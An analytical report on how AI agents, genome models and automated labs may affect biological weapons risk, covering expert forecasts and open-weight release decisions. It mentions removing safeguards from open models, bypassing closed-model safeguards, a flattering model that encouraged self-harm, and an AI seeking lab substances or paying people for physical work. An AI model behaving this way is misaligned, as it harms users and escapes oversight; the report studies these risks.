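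The Frontier Model Forum applies the distinction between easier access and new abilities to AI agents. Agents could help less expert people use existing tools, or help sophisticated people make something more harmful than they could make today.

AI agents could do the work of an attacker's colleagues as well as teach the attacker, a possibility Sandbrink described in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023). The Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes struggled partly because it is hard to coordinate a large team in secret. If agents let a few people do the scientific work of many, a secret programme would need fewer members.

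### Genomes that work

The most striking result in AI-assisted biological design came from the Evo models and did not depend on an agent. These models continue a DNA sequence much as a language model continues a sentence. Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026) describes how Brian Hie, Samuel King and their colleagues used them to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. The team started from a natural phage whose genome has fewer than 6,000 letters, compared with about 3 billion in the human genome.

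The models generated thousands of candidates, and the team made and tested nearly 300. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* reports that only 16 were viable, or about 1 in 19. Stanford calls the 16 exceptionally good, which could give the wrong impression that many of the others worked less well. A few of the 16 outperformed the natural phage, and a mixture of them killed bacteria that had become resistant to it.

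People did everything except write the sequences. They chose the natural phage as a model, determined what traits a working genome should have, and wrote the software that narrowed thousands of candidates to a few hundred. They had the DNA made and tested it in the laboratory. They also excluded viruses that cause human disease from the training data.

The result shows that AI can write a working viral genome, but it is much weaker evidence that AI could design a human pathogen. Chan and colleagues treat generating a genome, producing a viable organism and giving that organism dangerous properties as separate achievements. The working designs also stayed close to known viruses, and Hie himself says the biggest open questions are how to get more novelty and more control over the outcome.

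CAS, a scientific information service, concludes that building designs and finding ones that work is now a bigger obstacle to a phage treatment than computing. As genomes get longer, the number of designs that people must build and test rises much faster than the computing needed to generate them. A better model could reduce this work if more of its designs succeeded, but a hit rate of 1 in 19 for one of the simplest viruses still leaves a lot to do in the laboratory.

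### Agents that use biological tools

Design tools are hard to use, so an agent that operates them could lower the expertise a user needs, even if the tools never improve. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, RAND, 2026) found that the seven agents it tested could choose such tools and begin to use them. But running a tool is easier than getting a useful design out of it, and Lee and colleagues recommend testing directly whether agents can produce useful designs.

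Chan and colleagues report that Claude designed proteins on its own and that laboratory experiments confirmed they bind to their chosen targets. Another system, CRISPR-GPT, planned gene-editing experiments and wrote protocols that junior researchers carried out successfully. This is close to the semi-autonomous arrangement, with AI planning the work and people doing it by hand. But junior researchers are not complete beginners, and their success doesn't show how well they would have done without the system.

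SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compared AI agents with biologists who had doctorates and at least two years of coding experience. Every model beat the median expert on every task. Part of the advantage came from programming, where the experts were weakest. Models did best when there were published instructions and had more trouble with a problem that required biological creativity.

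SecureBio then checked one of the tasks in a real laboratory. In June 2025 an OpenAI model wrote the code for a robot that assembled pieces of DNA, and all three attempts succeeded. A human assistant supplied the kit's instructions, told the model where the materials were, gave it photographs of the equipment and passed error messages back to it. The assistant's work didn't require a doctorate, but the robot did the precise handling, and the task was a single well-documented step. SecureBio concluded that AI was making some technical steps accessible to more people without automating the whole process.

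### Automated and remote laboratories

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that customers direct over the internet. *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (OpenAI, 2026) describes connecting GPT-5 to one run by the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks. The goal was to make a harmless fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible. GPT-5 designed a batch of chemical mixtures, the laboratory's robots made and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds, the cost had fallen to $422 a gram, 40 per cent below the best published figure of $698.

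*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the technical paper by Smith, Wong and colleagues, reports 29,527 different mixtures over six months, while OpenAI's announcement gives more than 36,000. The paper also shows how much people contributed. Staff prepared the materials and loaded and unloaded the machines. They adjusted several ingredients because the robots dispensed them inaccurately, and bought others that GPT-5 had suggested. Halfway through, they improved the DNA and the cell extract used in every mixture. They also gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the previous record.

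Performance then jumped, but Smith and colleagues credit all these changes together, so nobody can tell how much of the saving came from GPT-5's own ideas. The record figure also comes from small tubes that staff tested by hand. Changing the container can greatly affect the result, even in a process that scientists have studied for years. The same mixture produced about ten times as much protein per litre in the tubes as in the robots' plates, probably because more oxygen reached it.

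The task suited automation unusually well because a machine could measure success from the protein's glow and each attempt used very little liquid. OpenAI acknowledges that it tested only one protein in one system, and that some practical details of laboratory work still require experienced operators.

Robots can do some of the lab work that novices find hard. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, a two-armed robot that is directed by AI agents and grew cells about as well as people did by hand, though only people who have such a specialised research robot would benefit.

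Commercial services are limited too. *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a biologist's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that there are only a handful of commercial cloud laboratories and that they need a lot of setup and consultation with staff. The consultant Nikki Teran found in a spring 2026 survey for NTI, *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, that most cloud laboratories could automate particular workflows but could not switch between tasks as a human researcher does. Teran called the gap between AI's abilities on a computer and its abilities in a laboratory a significant constraint.

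The people who keep these laboratories running also provide some security, because a trained scientist may notice suspicious work. Automation that replaced them would remove this safeguard as well as the need for their skills.

### Where things stand and what experts expect

SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2 December 2026), the model was highly capable but was not a "distinct step change" in biological ability. It scored about 61 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra. It improved slightly on a test about human pathogens but did worse than earlier models on molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. These scores exclude questions the model refused to answer, so they measure its ability rather than the help an ordinary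 user would get.

In one SecureBio test that is more relevant to autonomy, an agent has to rebuild a published biological AI tool using only the scientific papers about it. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored between 77.9 and 106.6 per cent, in some cases doing better than the published tool. An agent that can build its own tools requires less computing skill from its user than one that can only run existing software. Such an agent could also make keeping a dangerous tool private less useful. However, the test takes place entirely on a computer, so it doesn't measure laboratory work.

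The absence of a sudden jump is only mildly reassuring. Teran noted in spring that OpenAI was releasing a new GPT-5 model about every six weeks. With releases this frequent, each model can look much like the last even when the total change over a year is large. Models also already far outscore experts on some tests, and those tests may not detect improvements in the skills that matter next, such as recovering from a failed experiment.

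For a longer view, Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, drew on discussions with 21 experts in late 2025. The survey was meant to cover three years, but its predictions fall into two periods:

- **Within 6 to 18 months (roughly mid-2026 to mid-2027):** agents become much better at using biological software, especially for analysing data. Agents that design new proteins or organisms may lag behind. More automated laboratories connect to language models, and some systems run repeated cycles of design and testing.
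- **Within 2 to 5 years (roughly late 2027 to late 2030):** language models coordinate biological work as well as human experts or better, and routinely use sophisticated tools. They still struggle to design functions that are too far from anything in their training data.

In the spring update, Teran added that models which retrain themselves on a continuous stream of experiments could, within two to five years, remove the need for the laboratory expertise now required to turn a design into something that works. However, the same update described recent progress as incremental.

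These forecasts are hard to score because they give no probabilities and use vague phrases such as "significant improvements". The experts also disagreed about basic points, such as whether models like Evo were revolutionary or disappointing. Some thought biologists already had enough data and needed only a smarter system to make sense of it, while others thought the data was too messy and incomplete for a major advance.

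### Does autonomy make the novice trials obsolete?

People who answer yes point out that many novices went wrong before practical work began, and that the models often misled them. An agent that did the computer work itself would not depend on a beginner to ask good questions or spot bad answers. It would only have to tell the person what to do next, perhaps while watching through a camera. They therefore think that trials of how well a model teaches will soon measure the wrong thing.

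Others answer that physical work and feedback from experiments will remain the slow part. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a 2026 position paper, argues that agents are increasingly good at long-term planning and directing robots, but struggle with delicate manual work, ambiguous physical results and open-ended troubleshooting. GPT-5 needed tens of thousands of attempts to improve a harmless process with an obvious measure of success. A person trying to develop a new pathogen would have no comparably quick and safe way to find out how it spreads among people.

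Part of this disagreement is about speed and part is about skill. Suppose a project takes 3 months of thinking and 9 months of laboratory work. If an agent did all the thinking instantly, the project would still take 9 months. If the agent's choices were also good enough to halve the number of experiments, it would take 4.5 months. That could matter a great deal, because few people would persist with such a project for a year. But laboratory work can be slow without requiring much skill. An agent could make a patient beginner dangerous if the remaining steps are tedious but simple, but not if they require manual skill and the ability to notice problems.

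The most direct test would be to have beginners carry out a harmless laboratory project with an AI agent guiding them. If they succeeded far more often than people using an ordinary chatbot, the case that AI can work without an expert would be much stronger, especially if the agent could fix an experiment that had failed for an undocumented reason. Further support would come from automated laboratories that switched between unfamiliar tasks without help from staff, and from genome models whose designs worked more often even as the genomes got longer.

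The case for a lasting physical barrier would be stronger if scores on written tests kept rising while beginners' laboratory results did not improve. It would also be stronger if automated laboratories continued to need as many hours of skilled labour per project as they do now, or if agents succeeded only where a machine could easily measure the outcome. Demonstrations with robots mostly fit this pattern so far, but they involve early systems and carefully chosen tasks.

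### Who gains when AI does more

A trained person may gain more from a chatbot than a novice does, because the benefit depends on the user's questions and judgement. Training matters less with an agent that supplies both. The people who gain most from such an agent are those who already have what it lacks, such as a laboratory, money, materials and practical skill.

| Actor | Main gain from AI that only advises | Change if AI does much of the intellectual work |
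|---|---|---|
| Novice acting alone | Information and troubleshooting, often hard to use | Needs less knowledge, but still needs a laboratory and practical ability |
| Trained individual | Faster work and help outside their own field | Can do without some specialist colleagues |
| Organised group | Shared information that members can act on together | Can make up for missing experts with money, staff and equipment |
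| State programme | Small relative gain, because it already has experts | More projects at once, with fewer people who know the secret |

Organised groups probably rise furthest in this ranking. Chan and colleagues point out that a group can turn information into practical capacity by pooling skills and equipment, which a lone actor cannot do. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity* likewise shifts near-term concern towards well-funded non-state groups. A capable AI agent would fill some of the gaps in a group like Aum Shinrikyo, but the group would still need competent people in the lab and a plan for using what they made.

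Novices would gain as much capability only if the physical work also became easy, or if they could hand it to an automated laboratory that did little to vet requests. Until then, an agent reduces their lack of knowledge but not their other obstacles. Trained individuals lose some of their knowledge advantage over novices but keep their practical skills. Chan and colleagues single out insiders, who can get around the checks that would stop an outsider.

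States may gain most from the increase in the maximum possible harm, since they can afford to build and test many designs. Hie argues that natural pathogens are a greater risk than AI-designed ones because they are easier to obtain and produce. If so, the ability to design new pathogens matters most to programmes that want more than natural pathogens can provide and have the means to develop it. Righetti's figures exclude states and larger groups, so even if they are accurate, they could omit much of the risk that autonomy adds.

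## Why the same evidence leaves people apart

Nobody can measure the yearly chance of a man-made epidemic, so every estimate of it rests on judgement. Researchers have collected many such estimates, and in one case they asked the same people again after a major experiment. The estimates varied widely even among informed people, and most of those asked again changed theirs little.

### Forecasts overtaken by events

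For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Most of the specialists had a doctorate, and 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

The median expert said 0.3 per cent. The institute then described 13 advances in AI and asked how each would change the answer. The median rose to 1.5 per cent when experts were asked to suppose that models matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test by early 2026. Several other advances had a similar effect, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

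Experts also expected countermeasures to work. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25 per cent, but 0.4 per cent if governments and developers also adopted two sets of measures. The first was compulsory screening of DNA orders and customers. The second required leading models to be closed and protected against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). By these estimates, the measures together would remove roughly nine-tenths of the increase. Because the question combined closed weights with protection against jailbreaking, the answers don't show how much experts thought closed weights would achieve alone.

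The forecasters badly underestimated how soon models would improve. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to a TIME article republished by WISH Pittsburgh. Most participants did not expect a model to match the top virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025. The institute thinks models had probably also reached a second milestone, giving strong answers to long written questions about biological threats.

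Experts gave the 1.5 per cent figure for an imagined world in which AI had advanced faster than they expected, so it is not necessarily their estimate of the risk today. The figure may be higher partly because of what else they thought would be true of that world. A later survey also suggests that many specialists did not revise their estimates this way once the milestone had passed.

### What the laboratory trial changed

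For that survey, Parry and colleagues at the institute questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the Active Site trial's results came out. The median estimate of a large man-made outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3 per cent, although o3 had already matched the virologists. Some respondents may not have known about o3's result. The two surveys are not strictly comparable, because the second had a different mix of people and also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

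The second survey also found that answers varied widely around the median. A quarter of respondents put the chance at 0.005 per cent (1 in 20,000) or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, which is at least 200 times higher. All the figures include accidental releases from laboratories, so none of them is an estimate of deliberate attacks alone.

In the trial, 6.6 per cent of novices completed the core tasks with the internet alone and 5.2 per cent with models. Superforecasters came closest, with median predictions of 8 and 16 per cent. Virologists, who know the work best, predicted 30 and 40 per cent. The groups of forecasters were so small that the differences between them could be due to chance, but the order is what one would expect if specialists forget how hard their work is for a beginner.

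This result bears on an older argument over whether to trust superforecasters or specialists about biological catastrophe. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) favours superforecasters, partly because people who gave high estimates of catastrophe showed signs of a general pessimism. But superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-term questions, and as Williams points out in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, it remains open whether their skill extends to events decades away. The trial's outcome was also a short-term question, so it can't settle the matter.

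Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 people answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent. Estimates also moved closer together, but participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so some may have moved towards the group, which would not be evidence that their estimates were accurate.

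Parry and colleagues also asked people to suppose that a repeat of the trial with newer models found a much larger effect, a fivefold uplift in which 25 per cent of novices succeeded with models and 5 per cent without. The median estimate of the risk of an outbreak rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, which the institute describes as a doubling. This would make sense if novices account for only part of the risk and the rest comes from accidents, states and trained people. If a quarter of the risk came from novices and that quarter grew fivefold, the total would double. Respondents may also have thought that many novices who did well in a trial would still fail at a real attack.

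They did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for novices using models was a 7 per cent success rate in a 2026 repeat and 11 per cent in 2030. These forecasts deserve some caution because the earlier panel had predicted test scores so badly, although in the trial itself people had erred in the other direction by expecting too much of AI.

### A much higher figure

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), from MIT's FutureTech group and the University of Queensland, reports a number that sounds far more alarming. The study surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. Those who rated the category "weapons and cyberattacks" gave, on average, a 21 per cent chance that it would produce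 a catastrophe by late 2030 (95 per cent interval 15.1 to 27.5). Their average estimate was 12 per cent if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions.

The 12 per cent figure appeared in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), an article about biological weapons, but it is an estimate for a broader category, not for biological risk alone. The category also includes computer viruses, autonomous weapons and chemical, nuclear and explosive weapons, and $100 billion in losses could count as a catastrophe even if no one died. Axios gave the same figure for dangerous AI capabilities, then listed the weapons figure as "another" 12 per cent, which could lead readers to add the two. Saeri and colleagues warn that the categories overlap and that help with a biological weapon could plausibly belong in both.

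The method probably pushed the figure up too. The survey reports means, which a few very high answers can raise a lot. If nine people say 1 per cent and one says 90 per cent, the median is 1 per cent and the mean is almost 10. Participants rated only the risks they considered themselves expert in, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

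Another survey suggests that people can expect serious harm from AI without seeing its deliberate use as a weapon as the most likely cause. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. Forecasters most often expected critical infrastructure failures and cyberattacks, followed by harm from military systems, and ranked deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower, alongside transport accidents.

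| Survey | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | People cause an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | 0.3%, or 1.5% given certain AI abilities (medians) |
| Parry and colleagues | People cause an outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 2028 | 0.3%, later 0.2% (medians) |
| Saeri and colleagues | AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | Late 2025 to late 2030 | 21%, or 12% with precautions (means) |
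| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of all people | By 2030 | 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if rapid (medians) |

Much of the wide disagreement in the last column comes from differences between the questions, which are in the second column. The 200-fold spread within Parry and colleagues' panel is harder to explain, because everyone on the panel answered the same question.

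### Two readers of one trial

Bayes' rule shows how people can accept the same result, reason correctly and still disagree. Each person starts with their own probability for each possible answer, called a prior. They multiply each prior by the likelihood, which is how probable the observed result would be if that answer were true, and rescale the products to add up to 100 per cent.

The Active Site trial's pooled estimate was that models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Ratios are easier to handle as logarithms, since doubling and halving then become steps of equal size. If the uncertainty follows a normal curve on that scale, the relative likelihood of a true uplift *u* is:

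L(*u*) = exp[−(ln *u* − ln 1.4)² / 2*s*²]

Here *s* is the standard error. A 95 per cent interval spans 3.92 standard errors, so *s* = (ln 2.62 − ln 0.74) / 3.92, or about 0.32.

A hypothetical sceptic thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that models make no difference, a 15 per cent chance that they double the success rate and a 5 per cent chance that they multiply it by five. A hypothetical worried reader puts the same possibilities at 20, 40 and 40 per cent.

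| True uplift | Relative likelihood | Sceptic before | Sceptic after | Worried reader before | Worried reader after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 0.58 | 80% | 85% | 20% | 35% |
| 2 times | 0.54 | 15% | 15% | 40% | 65% |
| 5 times | 0.0004 | 5% | about 0% | 40% | about 0% |

Both readers abandon the fivefold effect, a large change of mind for the worried one. Their average estimates of the uplift also move closer together, falling from 3 to about 1.65 for the worried reader and from 1.35 to about 1.15 for the sceptic. But the sceptic still thinks models probably give a novice no help, while the worried reader thinks they probably double a novice's chances. The trial hardly affects that disagreement because its result is almost equally likely in either case.

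A bigger trial would not necessarily bring them closer to agreement. In ratio terms, 1.4 is almost exactly halfway between 1 and 2, so a more precise estimate of 1.4 would be evidence against both values and for a modest effect, which the example leaves out for simplicity.

The calculation treats the published interval as if it came from the data alone. That is reasonable if the original analysis used a weak prior, meaning one that had little influence on the result. A strong prior would have affected the interval, and the two readers would then be combining their own priors with that one as well as with the data.

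Even if the calculation is correct, it applies only to novices using models from mid-2025. A worried reader can accept that those models had no fivefold effect and still expect one from the next generation. This position has some basis, because good evidence about a model arrives well after its release. A participant at a 2025 roundtable noted that research shaping policy that year had come out in 2024 and tested models from 2022, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). The federation warns against assuming either that impressive answers will work in a laboratory or that today's obstacles will last.

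### Which past events count

A prior usually comes from a reference class, a set of past cases that someone thinks resemble the one in question. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on catastrophic risks for 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams reports that the participants disagreed about the historical rate for most of the biological questions. Some wanted to count only confirmed, successful attacks. Others wanted to include attempts and suspected attacks, or cases where someone might have used a biological weapon if they could have obtained one. Most chose the narrowest definition, which gave a rate of zero for most questions about biological weapons.

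No terrorist is known to have caused an epidemic, but a rate of zero can't be right for something that is possible, so people have to adjust it. One textbook method, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. It gives a yearly chance of 1 in 27 (3.7 per cent) when applied to the past 25 years, and 1 in 82 (1.2 per cent) when applied to the past 80. The estimates differ only because the counts start in different years. Both are well above what most specialists believe, which suggests that specialists rely on something besides a count of past attacks.

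The choice of comparison for AI matters as much. David Bellamy, a scientist who knows both AI and virus design, compares chatbots with the internet and machine translation, which had already made sensitive protocols easier to find. In *¿La IA puede crear armas biológicas?*, published by the Argentine news site El Destape, he argues that AI speeds up the search for information but that assembling a working virus still takes materials, equipment and technical knowledge. If chatbots are like those earlier technologies, the absence of a man-made pandemic since the 1990s is reassuring. Someone who compares a model with a patient expert tutor will find the history of search engines largely irrelevant, because few attackers have ever had such a tutor.

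People also imagine different attackers. The biologist François Belloux told El Destape that biological weapons are hard to aim and awkward to use, and that there are much better ways to kill people. Many forecasters in the 2022 tournament made the same argument about states and terrorist groups. It is a good argument about anyone with a military or political goal, but other forecasters replied that it does not apply to someone who wants to kill indiscriminately, and such people are so rare that past cases are of little use for estimating the risk they pose.

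### Who has to prove what

Peppin and colleagues hold that determining whether AI increases biological risk requires both a sound account of how it could and a robust way to test that account. Homeland Security Newswire grants that no public evidence shows an AI agent running a weapons project, but says this "should not end the inquiry". They can agree on every fact and still disagree about what to do until the question is settled.

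People who agree on the evidence can still disagree about whether to act, because they differ on how bad each possible mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *L* the loss from ignoring a real danger and *C* the loss from taking a needless precaution. Taking the precaution makes sense when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *L*). If *L* is 100 times *C*, a probability of about 1 per cent is enough to justify acting. If the two are equal, the probability must be more than 50 per cent. Someone who thinks the two losses are similar can therefore treat a lack of good evidence as a decisive objection to acting, while someone who thinks *L* is far larger may consider it irrelevant.

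Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2* describes a split in how people in a *Science* report reacted to Anthropic's five cases of scientists using Claude. Those with backgrounds in security and public health tended to see danger, while academics tended to play it down. Kristian Andersen, a virologist, saw "just basic research". Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, said nobody could tell from the published details whether the work had any link to a state weapons programme. He would want to see the researchers' publications, their funding, their institution's affiliations and evidence that the country has such a programme.

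Wain-Hobson writes for Biosafety Now, which campaigns against risky research on viruses, and he is openly scornful of the academics. He thinks scientists who hide their identity have already given grounds for suspicion. Still, the division he reports makes sense, because a security official who misses a threat may face a disaster, while a virologist is more likely to suffer from a false alarm that blocks legitimate work. Andersen worried that a company could decide by itself that a line of research was dangerous and shut it down.

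Both sides can cite some of the same statements. Marc Eloit, a retired virologist from the Institut Pasteur, said he had seen no case in Anthropic's account that would have been impossible without AI. He added that AI puts the same methods within reach of more people and so increases the risk of misuse. Readers who think the burden of proof lies with those raising the alarm will quote his first point, while those who think it lies with developers will quote the second.

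### How much weight to give a rare disaster

In Parry and colleagues' survey, the lower-quartile estimate of the risk of an outbreak was 0.005 per cent a year, and the upper-quartile estimate was 1 per cent. If an outbreak kills 100,000 people, the expected number of deaths is five a year on the lower estimate and 1,000 on the upper. But on either estimate the most likely number of deaths in any given year is zero, so a person who plans for the most likely outcome will reach a different conclusion from one who multiplies probability by harm.

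Neither habit is simply a mistake, since the multiplication relies on a guess at the probability. A formal model makes such guesses visible but does not make them more accurate. Righetti notes that experts have reached vastly different conclusions from similar models, and gives the examples of Matthew Bunn and John Mueller on nuclear terrorism and Ron Fouchier and Lynn Klotz on laboratory accidents.

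Saeri and colleagues found that their experts' average severity ratings were fairly close, but that the experts differed sharply on the probability of the worst outcomes. The 2022 tournament shows this pattern more clearly. For an engineered pathogen that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the median superforecaster gave a 0.8 per cent chance and the median biological risk expert 3 per cent, about a fourfold difference. For one that causes human extinction by 2100, the figures were 0.01 and 1 per cent, a hundredfold difference. For natural pathogens that kill a tenth of humanity, where history offers more guidance, the two groups nearly agreed, at 1 and 0.85 per cent.

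For smaller disasters, the order reversed. Experts expected fewer attacks with more than 100,000 deaths by 2050 than superforecasters did, and their median forecast was zero. This seems inconsistent with their much higher estimates of extinction risk. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their overall estimates with specific ways a disaster could happen, or may have been thinking of ones the questions didn't cover, such as an AI releasing a pathogen itself. Only seven biological risk experts completed the final survey, so a few different answers could have changed their medians. Still, how far apart the two groups seem depends on which disasters a reader cares about most.

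Kevin Esvelt of MIT said that nothing in Anthropic's account was evidence of an imminent attack. He is still alarmed by the combination of AI that speeds up advanced biology, dependence on foreign raw materials for medicines and vaccines, and falling public trust in health agencies. The last two concern how badly a country would cope with an outbreak. Belloux's point that biological weapons are unattractive doesn't address them, because it is about how often someone will attempt an attack.

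### Evidence that few people can see

The 2022 tournament was partly meant to test whether people with different views could persuade one another. For most questions, participants wrote their reasons and discussed them in teams. The organisers left catastrophic and extinction risks from pathogens out of that process because a detailed discussion might have produced dangerous information. Participants gave only numbers on those questions, before and after the tournament.

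By the end, superforecasters had cut their estimate of the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen to about a tenth of what it had been, while the experts' estimate had risen slightly. The secrecy may not have caused this divergence, since half of the 14 biological risk experts dropped out before the final survey. But the rule removed the best chance to learn whether the experts had reasons that would have changed the superforecasters' minds.

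People with access to secret results base their views on different evidence from everyone else. The public can't tell whether strong evidence alarmed them or they were alarmed before they saw it. The Federation of American Scientists reports a proposal to publish general findings and share sensitive details with selected people through protected channels. That would help officials decide, but it would persuade outsiders only if the selected people included informed sceptics.

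### Suspicion about motives

In September 2026, the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina asked whether recent warnings about AI were a ploy to make the technology look powerful before companies sold shares to the public. In her article, which Portside republished as *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), she also wondered whether the warnings distracted from other complaints, such as the industry's wealth and its use of natural resources. She said she didn't know and guessed that the truth lay somewhere in the middle.

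Her question is fair, because a developer that calls its own product dangerous is saying that it is powerful. Companies that sell closed models may also gain if governments restrict open ones. But companies can have a commercial reason to reassure people too. Jason Kelly heads Ginkgo Bioworks, the firm whose automated laboratory GPT-5 directed. He told El Destape that the AI could not take control because staff refused to give it substances it asked for. Ginkgo sells laboratory automation, so it benefits if customers and regulators think such systems are safe. Olivia Scharfman of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, also assumes that an AI would need people to do physical work, but worries that it could pay them to do it.

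Readers who suspect a developer's motives have less reason to change their minds when it warns of danger, though the warning may still be true. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that current models are seriously dangerous, and then a developer issues a warning. If the reader thinks the developer would be 80 per cent likely to issue one if the danger were real and 10 per cent likely if it weren't, the warning should raise their estimate to about 67 per cent. If they think the developer would be 60 per cent likely to issue one for publicity even if the danger weren't real, their estimate should rise only to 25 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the same announcement can alarm one reader and barely affect another.

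A company can reduce this effect by giving outsiders a way to check its claims, or by acting on its own warning in ways that hurt its interests. The Active Site trial is less affected because it used independent random assignment and blind assessment. Someone who distrusts the whole industry can still learn from the trial's result, but has much less reason to change their mind on hearing that an unpublished test alarmed a developer.

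## What releasing the weights changes

If AI makes a biological attack easier, both closed and open models can contribute. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights therefore needs to know how much more dangerous the model becomes when anyone can download it.

### What a developer gives up

A developer that keeps a model closed can enforce its safeguards, monitor its use and withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why publishing the weights ends all three kinds of control.

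People who run a model on their own computers can switch off the filters around it and alter the model so that it stops refusing. Thousands of text models with their safeguards disabled already exist. RAND tested several open-weight models in 2026 and found that their safeguards were easy and cheap to remove. Many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to do this, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but one skilled person can share an altered copy with everyone else.

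The developer also can't see what people ask the model. Anthropic would not have known about its five cases if the scientists had run an open model at their institute. Casper and colleagues add that researchers struggle to track how far open models have spread and what people do with them. A lack of reported misuse is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an open model than for a closed one.

Finally, nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated a closed model, GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

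A decision to release a model's weights has to account for everything people may later do with the model, including with software that does not exist yet. The Frontier Model Forum warns that general AI systems and biological tools may together create greater risks than either creates alone. A model that passes every test may become more capable months later, when someone connects it to a better design tool.

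Irreversibility matters less if the model will soon be obsolete. If another developer would have published an equally capable model four months later, the first release brings the danger forward by four months. But every developer can make this argument if it expects the others to keep releasing models, even if they would all prefer that everyone wait.

### Closed safeguards also fail

The alternative to an open model is usually a closed one with imperfect safeguards. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested leading developers' safeguards for *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and found that their strength varied greatly between companies and types of risk. Some held up well, but others could be bypassed quickly and cheaply. Account controls have gaps too. A platform that Anthropic had banned regained access within days.

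How much a release matters depends on how much more often an open model's safeguards fail than a closed model's. Suppose 100 people want dangerous help. A closed model's safeguards stop 80 of them, while an open model's stop 30, because some people never bother to remove the safeguards. Publishing the weights would raise the number who get help from 20 to 70. If the closed model's safeguards stopped only 40 people, the number would rise from 60 to 70, so poor safeguards on closed models weaken the case against publishing.

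Closed models have an advantage over time because their developers can repair weaknesses once someone finds them. Open weights may also make closed models less secure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers can study an open model to find flaws that similar closed models share and that are harder to find using the closed models alone.

Publishing the weights also changes little for someone who needs only the harmless-looking laboratory help that, as 1a3orn pointed out, closed models already give.

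### The marginal-risk test

The usual way to make the comparison is to ask what a release adds to what people can already do. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, credits this idea of marginal risk to Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 paper on open models. For biological risk, a developer could apply it in five steps:

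1. Specify the attacker and the task, such as a novice planning a particular piece of laboratory work.
2. Measure how well that person does with published literature and the web.
3. Measure how well they do with the best open models already available.
4. Measure how well they do with closed models, including any difficulty in getting past the safeguards.
5. Measure how well they do with the new model after someone has removed its safeguards, and compare the result with the best alternative.

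If the person's chance of success is *L* with the literature, *O* with existing open models, *C* with closed models and *M* with the new one, the uplift from the release is:

Marginal uplift = *M* − max(*L*, *O*, *C*)

The measured effect of a release can depend on the comparison. Suppose the chances are 2 per cent with the literature, 4 per cent with existing open models, 3 per cent with closed models and 5 per cent with the new model. The release adds one percentage point over the existing open models. A developer that compared its model only with the literature would report an increase of three points, while one that tested it with its safeguards intact might find no increase.

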